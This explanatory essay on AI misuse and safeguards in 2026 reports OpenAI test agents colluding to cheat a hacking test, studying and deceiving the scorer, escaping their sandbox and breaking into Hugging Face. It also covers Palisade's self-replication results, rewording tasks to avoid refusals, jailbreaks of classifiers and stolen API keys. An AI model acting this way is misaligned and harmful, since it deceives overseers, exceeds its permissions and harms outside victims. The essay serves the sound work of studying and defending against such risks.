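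The evaluator METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research then studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to work separately, used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could use, accounted for roughly 5 percent.

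The agents found a general way to cheat within hours, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them for obvious cheating. They therefore set out to learn how it worked so they could trick it, which was the most common reason they gave for joining the attack. Their final goal was to pass a test, and this led them to cheat, then to hide the cheating, then to study the scorer and finally to break into another company. OpenAI wanted none of these steps, but each makes sense as a means to the one before it.

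Much of the pressure came from problems that could not be solved honestly, or at least never had been. No model had ever found a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. These were 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

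(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) = 47.

Agents were also more likely to join in the longer they worked on a task.

OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded similar behaviour during training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received the reward. Developers can in principle train such behaviour away, but one of the training runs behind the research model made searching for forbidden routes of this kind more common.

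### Misalignment or poor containment?

Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, said in SC Media's *Hugging Face 'attacker' revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox* that the incident was "less about models 'going rogue'" than about infrastructure and controls. He said any goal-seeking system will take whatever path reaches its objective, so the barriers have to be outside the agent, where it can't override them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists several mitigating facts, including that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking, but still calls the case a textbook example of misalignment. In the classic thought experiment, an AI that turns the whole world into paperclips is also only following its instructions, which were to make as many paperclips as possible.

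These views differ less than they seem to, because Brandwine's description of a goal-seeking system nearly restates instrumental convergence, and he draws an engineer's conclusion from it. The incident is strong evidence that capable agents can adopt harmful sub-goals their operator did not want, including gaining access and control, but much weaker evidence that they seek power as a lasting aim. The agents pursued test results, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though they worked hard to deceive the scorer. OpenAI could still switch them off, and it deactivated the research model afterwards.

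The agents did not put their own survival first either. They recruited "sacrificial" agents to end their own runs early, giving up their chance of passing, to learn how the scorer reacted. One agent's reasoning included the line "We should obey collective", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). This fits Bostrom's point that a software agent need not value its own copy, but it fits less well with the idea that each agent cared only about its own score. OpenAI thinks the habit of collaborating spread from training exercises that rewarded agents for working together.

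Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The trend in ability is clear, but the frequency of such behaviour is harder to establish. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked its own tests and found 141,006 runs in which a model had open internet access by mistake. According to Zvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, the model broke into real companies in three of them, or about one run in 47,000. In one of the three, the model realised that the target was real and stopped. An operator that runs millions of agents should expect some such cases, though one that runs only a few might never see any.

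### What changes when the operator is hostile

OpenAI did not want anyone outside its test to come to harm. An operator that does want to cause harm has to give up one of the simplest rules for controlling an agent, a ban on breaking into strangers' computers. An agent that fixes software can do its job under that ban. If the agent's job is to break into computers, it needs a narrower rule, such as a list of countries to leave alone, and it is easier to overlook something when writing such a list.

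Unwanted behaviour is also harder to notice when agents are meant to attack. OpenAI's monitoring software raised an alert in June because agents were scanning a network they had no legitimate reason to scan. If an agent is supposed to attack 200 organisations and attacks 201, the extra attack looks like initiative. The operator might find out only when the victim turns out to be an ally or a company in its own country.

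A hostile operator may also leave out effective safeguards. In OpenAI's later experiments, a model's tendency to attack systems outside its task fell more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and instructions that customers get. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. Hostile operators can't use the filters that block hacking, because those would block the attack too. But they can still tell their agents to stay within limits or have a second model check the agents' actions, and a well-organised intelligence service would have good reason to do both. A criminal who downloads a model, strips out its refusals and wants quick results probably won't do either.

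Secrecy adds to the danger because it makes accidents harder to investigate. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood, and Hugging Face shared what it had reconstructed from its own records. A covert unit can't ask its victim what happened or hire outside investigators without exposing itself. If it has an accident, other units may never hear of it and may repeat it. Large states can partly make up for this with their own testers, but investigations are hard even with testers. The METR and Redwood team had too much data to read in the time available, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that the model's analysis was deceptive.

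### Releasing a harmful agent on purpose

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, has argued that the fastest route to a rogue AI is a person who builds one deliberately. His 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. Bengio regards the brain as a biological machine, so he concludes that computers could in principle match and then surpass its intelligence. Once the method for building such a system is known and widely available, he argues, a single person who wants to kill on a vast scale could build one and give it that goal.

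Bengio writes that people with genocidal wishes have always existed, but they are rare and have lacked the means. Nuclear weapons need huge amounts of capital and expertise, and each bomb destroys only a city or a region. A superintelligent agent that needed only software and affordable hardware would remove those limits. Bengio wrote that AI was not yet capable enough to carry out genocidal instructions. His argument depends on AI becoming intelligent enough and on the hardware being affordable. The second condition may fail even if the first is met, because the strongest models may continue to need data centres that a lone killer can't get.

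*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, also treats the deliberate release of dangerous agents as a form of malicious use, alongside bioterrorism and mass persuasion. The paper adds that a few people believe AI should eventually replace humanity, and that some of them might release an uncontrolled system because they see this as progress, rather than out of hatred.

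In April 2023 an anonymous user tried a crude version of deliberate release. The user took Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop, and gave it goals that included destroying humanity and achieving immortality. The agent, called ChaosGPT, looked up nuclear weapons on the internet, tried without success to recruit another AI agent and posted threats on Twitter. It achieved nothing. It could not plan far ahead or break into computers, and it depended on a commercial model that OpenAI could have cut off. But giving it a destructive goal was easy, and later agents can both plan far ahead and break into computers.

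An agent released on purpose also does not need to develop unwanted sub-goals to resist shutdown, because its operator can instruct it to. It is then as hard to stop as an agent that developed that goal on its own. The main practical question is whether it could keep running after its operator gave up control.

### Can an agent copy itself to other computers?

Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested part of this question in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026. They gave an agent one instruction, to break into a target computer and install a working copy of a model there, together with the software that runs it as an agent. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered when the researchers queried it. Each target had one easily exploited flaw and no defences behind it.

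The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT are closed models and can't do that, so they installed a copy of a Qwen model instead. Many attempts ended because the model refused. Air and colleagues exclude these attempts from their success rates, but the last column of the table includes them.

| Model | Working copies, out of attempts without a refusal | Success rate | Rate with refusals counted as failures |
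|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 of 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0% | 0% |
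| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |

The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 took nine months. The best result among the open-weight models came from one of the smaller ones, which runs on a single data-centre chip that anyone can rent for $1 to $2 an hour.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one run, an agent spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. Each copy passed the original instruction on to the next.

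Agents like this will multiply in the wild only if each copy produces more than one successor on average before someone removes it. When copies of the largest Qwen model attacked a second target, 10 of 114 attempts succeeded, so a copy would need 11.4 attempts on average to produce one successor. If each attempt took the 30 to 60 minutes that Air and colleagues give for a replication, this would take roughly 6 to 11 hours. They cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intruder, which would give a copy enough time to produce more than one successor.

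The researchers think the main obstacle is probably finding computers to attack. A copy would need about a dozen that it can reach, that have an easily exploited flaw and no other protection, and that contain expensive AI chips. Few computers on the internet meet all these conditions. The researchers did not test whether their agents could find such computers; they told the agents where the target was.

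Refusals also slowed the chain. At the third target, the copies refused in 327 of 421 attempts and succeeded in only six, or about one new copy for every 70 attempts. But the refusals were inconsistent, and describing the task differently often avoided them. Anyone planning to release such an agent could also remove the refusals from any open-weight model beforehand by training it further.

The study measures models' ability to self-replicate, not their inclination to do so. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own tests, although measured ability rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. Models have tried to copy themselves under particular conditions. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus did so in 35 to 80 percent of trials after further training on documents indicating that its maker would retrain it to comply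 with harmful requests, compared with 0.5 percent otherwise. Current models' low inclination to self-replicate is reassuring about accidents, but it does not protect against deliberate release, because the operator needs only to instruct the model to copy itself.

OpenAI expects hostile groups to copy the kind of cooperation that its own agents showed, and to use it on purpose.

### Does self-interest restrain operators?

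A common reply to all this is that nobody wants to lose control of their own weapon. Bengio thinks this could even bring rival powers such as the United States, China and Russia to agree on limits, since a rogue AI would be dangerous to people of every nationality. A simple inequality helps to test the claim. An operator who thinks only of their own interests will let an agent act without approval when

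G > p × L.

G is the operator's expected gain from delegating to an agent rather than keeping people in charge, p is the chance of losing control, and L is the loss the operator would then suffer. None of these terms includes the loss to everyone else.

The numbers below are invented, and p is 2 percent throughout.

| Operator | G | L | p × L | Delegates? | Highest p it would accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
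| Cautious state at peace | 10 | 2,000 | 40 | No | 0.5% |
| State losing a war | 100 | 200 | 4 | Yes | 50% |
| Group that wants mass death | 10 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Any |

If losing control would do 100,000 units of harm to the rest of the world, each decision to delegate does an expected 2,000 units of harm to other people. The state that is losing the war accepts that expected harm to others for a gain of 100 units.

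The reply works best for the cautious state, which has a lot to lose and little need to hurry. Rulers who worry about coups already take care over who commands their troops, and they should be at least as careful with machines. But an operator acts on its own estimate of p, which may be far below the true value. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. OpenAI's technical report dates the agents' takeover of an internal system to 26 June. The next day the company's staff traced an alert to the hacking test and decided they did not need to stop it. The agents kept using the system until it broke down under the load on 4 July. OpenAI then took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. The escape that led to Hugging Face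 began the next day. OpenAI had strong selfish reasons to prevent this, and more expertise than almost any government.

The inequality also assumes that someone makes a deliberate decision. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists and found that human oversight tends to decline as agents prove useful. Operators check the results less critically and gradually hand over authority that they never meant to give. A state could end up with an arrangement that its leaders would have rejected if asked. Delegation can also benefit one person while the state as a whole bears the risk, as when an officer earns a promotion because his or her agents bring in good intelligence.

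For cyberattacks, L may be small even for a cautious state, because most of the damage from a runaway agent would fall on other countries. The NotPetya worm of 2017, which the United States and Britain attribute to Russian military intelligence, was aimed at Ukraine but spread around the world and also hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. The Russian state suffered little compared with the foreign companies that lost billions.

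A state that is losing a war has more to gain from delegation (a larger G), because delegation might save it, and less at stake if it loses control (a smaller L), because its leaders expect to lose power or their lives anyway. Its risk of losing control (p) is probably higher too, since it has less time for testing. It might delegate even if it fully agreed with Bengio's warning. Competition can also push a state that isn't losing to delegate, because it may lose if its rival delegates first and it still approves each step by hand.

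Self-interest does give most operators a reason to pay for better control. Cutting p from 2 to 1 percent is worth 20 units to the cautious state in the table and 2 to the losing state. But operators will buy the kind of control that protects themselves. The designers of the Russia-based drone swarm, for example, listed Russian systems for it to spare but apparently not civilians.

A group that wants mass death would gain nothing from lowering p if a runaway agent went on killing. In practice, though, L is rarely zero for such a group. Some apocalyptic groups expect their own members to survive and rule afterwards, and any group seeking mass death would count it as a failure if its agent escaped and then stopped killing. These are weak restraints, since a group with little else to lose can accept a high risk of failure. The reply about self-interest answers Bengio's argument only if it holds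 for every operator with access to a sufficiently dangerous agent.

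## Safeguards run by AI companies

Self-interest won't restrain an operator with little to lose, but the company that runs the model may still be able to stop them. The company's ability to do so matters most with criminals and small groups, who can rarely build a strong model themselves.

Much of the public evidence about how well these safeguards work comes from Anthropic, which has described several of its failures. But it chooses which cases to publish, and it can't describe misuse it never noticed.

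### Identity and location checks

A company's first chance to stop a malicious customer is at sign-up, when it can ask for a phone number and a payment card and reject connections from countries it doesn't serve. These checks show whose name is on the account and where the connection appears to come from, but not who is using it. The Russia-based drone team, for example, got round Anthropic's location check by connecting through rented servers.

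On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected defenders. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either one, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

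A company can require stronger proof of identity, such as a passport and a live selfie, but criminals have got around these checks too. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 lured people to lookalike websites, where they completed a genuine identity check for another online service. The criminal then took over the verified session.

### Refusals and classifiers

Developers train their models to decline harmful tasks, including those requested by accepted customers. A model has only the text it receives, so it usually can't check whether a user's stated purpose is true. GTG-1002's operators, for instance, said they worked for legitimate security firms. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spying tools, but refused less consistently when the user split the work into harmless-looking parts.

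Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the main model's answers during a conversation and block those that look dangerous. They are separate from the main model, so a user who has talked it into helping must still get past them. Users can sometimes trick classifiers with unusual prompts, which is called jailbreaking.

A jailbreak led to the June export controls. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic then tested weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the jailbreak, but it reports that researchers at the US government's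 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

The episode also showed that companies and governments had no common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it requires and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools scores 0 overall.

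The scale measures uplift, meaning how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do with other tools, so the same jailbreak becomes less serious as those tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else would have been serious, but it would score zero today because ordinary scanning tools detect the flaw.

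### Monitoring, bans and shared intelligence

Even a classifier that blocks 99 percent of attempts will probably fail against someone who keeps trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in 100 gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 percent.

Monitoring across sessions can detect a user who has had dozens of requests blocked. In a report on misuse, Anthropic (2025) describes tools that summarise large numbers of conversations so that investigators can look for patterns. Looking across conversations is the best defence against a harmful project that a user has divided into innocent-looking requests, because it can link those requests. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity of GTG-1002 eventually exposed the group.

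Counting the techniques an account uses gives investigators a poor guide to which patterns matter, so Anthropic is developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps of an attack in sequence, according to Guru and colleagues.

Monitoring usually comes too late to stop the first harmful answer, and it requires records. Some business customers have agreements that the AI company will keep no records of their requests. The covert platform that gave life scientists access to Claude used a service that kept no records to hide their requests. Resellers also make monitoring harder because they pass many people's requests through one account. One reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

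When investigators confirm misuse, they close the accounts. This interrupts the work, but a determined group can open new accounts. The developers of the life-science platform returned within days of a ban in May 2026, and within weeks they were using consumer subscriptions under new identities. Banned users also keep any software they have already built.

Sharing intelligence helps because each company sees only part of an operation. In one fraud case, Claude wrote messages for more than 4,700 fake dating profiles while other companies' models suggested replies and made pictures. Anthropic passed details to those companies, and to Apple and Google, whose stores distributed the apps. Anthropic also receives information from others, such as the tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner that led it to the propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

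Anthropic has also promised to give the US government its threat reports before publication and to let officials test powerful models before release. This helps against foreign spies and criminals, but it offers little protection if that government is itself misusing AI.

### How well the safeguards have worked

Anthropic detected GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. Closing accounts one at a time limits the damage but may warn the attackers that they are being watched. Anthropic hasn't said when the campaign began, so outsiders can't calculate how long the group went unnoticed, but a handful of break-ins succeeded in that time.

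Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni weapons group's requests, but not enough to prevent it from testing a rocket. Partial blocking still slows a group down, and it can push users towards weaker models. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, restricted the bird flu researcher to its least capable models. A safeguard can therefore reduce uplift without stopping the user. The benefit is how much more capable the blocked model is than the best alternative, so it shrinks as other models improve.

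Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the period its September report covers. This is consistent with strong safeguards, but the test was short, because Fable 5 had been available for only about nine weeks by the end of August. The Mythos models went only to selected organisations, and attackers could also use Opus models that had weaker safeguards and were capable enough for the break-ins in the report.

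### Why false alarms are costly

Security professionals do much of what attackers do. They break into systems with permission, write working attacks to prove that a flaw is real and take malware apart. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited:** work that helps attackers far more than defenders, such as ransomware or sabotage of a water supply.
- **High-risk dual use:** work that professionals do every day but that could do great harm, such as writing attacks on software flaws.
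- **Low-risk dual use:** work that mostly helps defenders, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find.
- **Benign:** ordinary tasks such as debugging or installing updates.

Whether high-risk dual-use work is criminal or legitimate depends on who is doing it and who authorised it. Neither can be determined from the request, so Fable 5's classifiers block such requests. They also block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this policy a safety margin, and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

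A simple calculation shows why a stronger model needs a larger margin. Let p be the probability that a request is malicious, H the harm from answering a malicious one and C the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Blocking does less harm on average when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

p > C ÷ (C + H).

If H is 99 times C, the company should block any request with more than a 1 percent chance of being malicious. If a more capable model raises H to 999 times C, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent, and 999 in 1,000 requests at that threshold are legitimate.

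Those false alarms can weaken security, because a defender who can't get help may leave a flaw unfixed or switch to a model with fewer safeguards. AppSec Santa (2026), a security website, reported that Anthropic's filter blocked a request to analyse a worm that targets Claude Code. In its later list for Fable 5, Anthropic classed malware analysis as benign.

A company can reduce the problem by learning more about the user. Suppose a request has a 1 percent chance of being malicious, and attackers are only a twentieth as likely as legitimate users to pass an identity check. If the user passes, the chance falls to about 0.05 percent, below even the stricter threshold. AI companies now run verification programmes based on this reasoning. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton recounts how Claude Code blocked his security work and how Anthropic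 approved him for dual-use work a few days after he applied.

### Strong models for defenders first

Anthropic now offers verified users three levels of access, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out. All three include its Mythos models.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
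| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None, and the US government helps with the review |

Every level forbids extortion, physical damage and the mass destruction of data. Users must normally let Anthropic keep records of their requests so it can check how they use their extra freedom.

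The programme grew alongside a more exclusive one, Project Glasswing. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, for defensive work. In May it changed its rules to let these organisations warn others about threats they found (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*).

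OpenAI started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. In April it added new levels. The highest gave users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further for security work, which refuses fewer legitimate requests and can analyse software without its source code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* says the company was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also gave the model to CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute for testing.

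OpenAI has published an example of how verifying users changes a model's responses. When a user asked the ordinary GPT-5.5 for an attack on a known web software flaw, it refused and offered a tool to check for vulnerable versions. For a verified user, the same model built a vulnerable test server and the code to attack it.

Giving defenders strong models first is meant to let them find and fix flaws before attackers have comparable models. A head start protects an organisation only if it is longer than the time needed to find the flaw, write a fix and install it. If those steps take 30, 30 and 60 days, a six-month lead is enough. A factory that updates its machines once a year may gain nothing from the same lead, and could be worse off if attackers learn about the flaw by studying the fix.

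One objection is that private companies decide who counts as a defender. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. The US government also has a say in who gets the highest level of access, which is a reason for caution if an applicant defends a country that the United States spies on. Under the export controls, defenders lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else. On 26 June the US government approved renewed access for some American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating over the other American and foreign partners.

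The entry requirements leave out other defenders. Individuals can get only the lowest level of access. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can get Red Team Access only if it has existed for at least a year and employs two certified testers. These rules are reasonable precautions, but they favour large organisations that already have good security teams.

Vetting also can't establish what someone will do later. The alleged ringleader of the Korean gang had worked as a professional security tester. An attacker linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted. A record of such rewards is normally a sign of a legitimate researcher. AI companies therefore have good reason to monitor verified users as well as check their identity.

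How long defenders will keep their lead is uncertain. By October 2026, six months after a few large companies first got Mythos Preview, individual researchers could apply for Mythos models and expect an answer in two days. Wider access helps defenders who missed the first round, but it also gives impostors more chances to gain access. The lead also depends on how quickly other developers catch up. Kimi K2.7 reproduced the findings in Amazon's report, but those flaws were fairly easy to find, so the result doesn't show that it could match Mythos on hard ones.

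### Stolen keys and fraudulent resellers

Attackers can avoid identity checks by using someone else's account, for example with a stolen API key. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program send requests to a model, which are billed to the key's owner. Developers often leave keys in public code, phone apps or websites by mistake, and criminals use automated tools to search for them.

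Attackers can sell a stolen key or use it to get computing power at the owner's expense. Using it also helps hide them, because the AI company's records point to the owner. The French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating between them to blend in with the owners' normal traffic. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates spent about three weeks using one victim's key to attack others, including a French retail chain.

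The owners were billed more than $100,000 a day in fraudulent charges in some cases that Mandiant, Google's incident response company, handled in 2026. The total reached $1 million in the worst cases, according to Help Net Security. Underground shops resell the access for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

Some resellers cheat their customers as well. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

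GTG-50020, the criminal who hijacked identity checks, stole keys from a company that supplies AI services and then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The stated aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model. More than a dozen approaches failed, and the criminal never broke into Anthropic's own systems. But the attempt shows that outside companies with early access can become targets, and that giving strong models to more of them creates more places to attack.

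A stolen API key does not normally switch off refusals or classifiers, which examine the request regardless of who pays for it. The danger is greater if the key belongs to a verified security team, because the thief may get its relaxed safeguards too. Anthropic therefore bans API keys at the two higher levels of its programme. At the lowest level, it allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will allow none. The ShinyHunters affiliates got three weeks of use from one key, which a seven-day expiry would have limited to one week. Expiry works less well if malware remains on the owner's computer and steals each replacement key.

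### Limits on government use

AI companies can also restrict what their own governments do with their models. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other AI companies. The department later sought to use Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

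Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic asked for two exceptions. It would not allow mass domestic surveillance of Americans, which it said violates fundamental rights. It also would not allow fully autonomous weapons, because it considered today's models too unreliable. These limits are narrower than they may sound, because the first does not mention surveillance of foreigners and the reason for the second would no longer apply if models became reliable enough.

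The negotiations failed. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth issued the formal decision on 3 March under two laws. The designation allows the government to stop the department from using Claude and to stop defence contractors from using it in their work for the department.

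Anthropic challenged both designations and has won one case and lost the other. In August a federal judge in California called the first designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

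The courts reached different results partly because the laws differ. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law requires a bad motive by the supplier, and the California judge found none. Two of the three appeals judges held that the second law does not require a bad motive, so it was enough that Claude might fail when the military needed it. The evidence was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The department feared that a refusal during active operations could lead to deaths.

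The appeals court also relied on the fact that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory change it through updates. By then the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stands unless Anthropic succeeds.

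The government reasonably argues that commanders must be able to rely on their tools, and that elected officials should decide which lawful operations to carry out. But 17 former national security officials told the court that no company can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation. The ruling also conflicts with Forethought's proposal that AI should refuse to help with a coup, because such a model must be able to refuse an order from the government, and the court counted refusals as evidence of risk.

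Despite the dispute, Anthropic and the government still cooperate to some extent. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described relations after the export controls as a "fragile truce", and the government now helps Anthropic review applicants for its highest level of cyber access. But by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. One company's limits may therefore change only which model a government uses, not what the government does, unless the company's competitors set the same limits or the law requires them.

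## Governments that run their own models: theft, copying, open weights and chips

A government that dislikes one AI company's limits can switch to another supplier, but running a model on its own computers gives it far more freedom. No company can then read its requests, block them or close its account, and its engineers can train the model to stop refusing. It can get such a model in four ways, and each needs a different safeguard.

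| Way to get a model | What it takes | Main safeguard proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Steal the weights | A break-in or an insider | Better security at AI companies |
| Copy a model's abilities by distillation | Millions of its answers, and chips to train on them | Detecting and blocking the copying |
| Download an open-weight model | Computers to run it | Holding back the strongest models, or safeguards that survive retraining |
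| Train a model from scratch | Thousands of advanced chips, data and skilled engineers | Export controls on chips and on rented computing power |

### Stealing the weights

A model's weights are a large file, and a thief who copies it gets the result of all the developer's training. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. At one byte per parameter, its weights would take up 2.8 terabytes.

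Size alone does not prevent theft. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, Anthropic reports. But a company can limit how much data leaves the computers that hold its weights. If the limit were 10 gigabytes a day, copying a file the size of K3 would take

2,800 ÷ 10 = 280 days,

which would give the company many more chances to notice.

The research organisation RAND set out five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, and defined each by the strongest attacker it should stop.

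| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Days of work and $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy victims | Weeks and $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, months and $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading spy agencies | 100 people, a year and $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, years and $1 billion |

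To move up the scale, a company must keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer employees access to them and plan for the possibility that one of those employees is a spy. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it.

AI companies disclose too little about their security for outsiders to place them on this scale with confidence. The security standard Anthropic adopted for its strongest model in May 2025 was meant to stop criminals and most insiders, which is close to SL3. It was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company.

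In 2026, the criminal who went after an unreleased Claude model never got into Anthropic's own systems, but OpenAI left its own agents in control of an internal system for a week after an alert. OpenAI may guard its weights much more closely than that system, but a similarly slow response could help a spy.

The law adds little protection against the theft of model weights. In January 2025, the US government introduced an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce the framework, and a November 2026 rule removed the control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The licence requirement could have stopped companies from selling their weights abroad, but it could not have prevented theft.

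Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state hacking groups it tracks. It points out that people no longer have to break in to clone some of a model's abilities, because they can collect its answers through ordinary customer access.

### Copying a model through distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The student reads a question and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. A common measure of its error on each token is

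error = −ln(p),

where p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. If p was 10 percent, the error is 2.3, and if it was 90 percent, the error is 0.1. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average error over a very large number of answers. The student ends up with an imitation of the teacher's behaviour, and its developer never sees the teacher's weights. Developers routinely use distillation on their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

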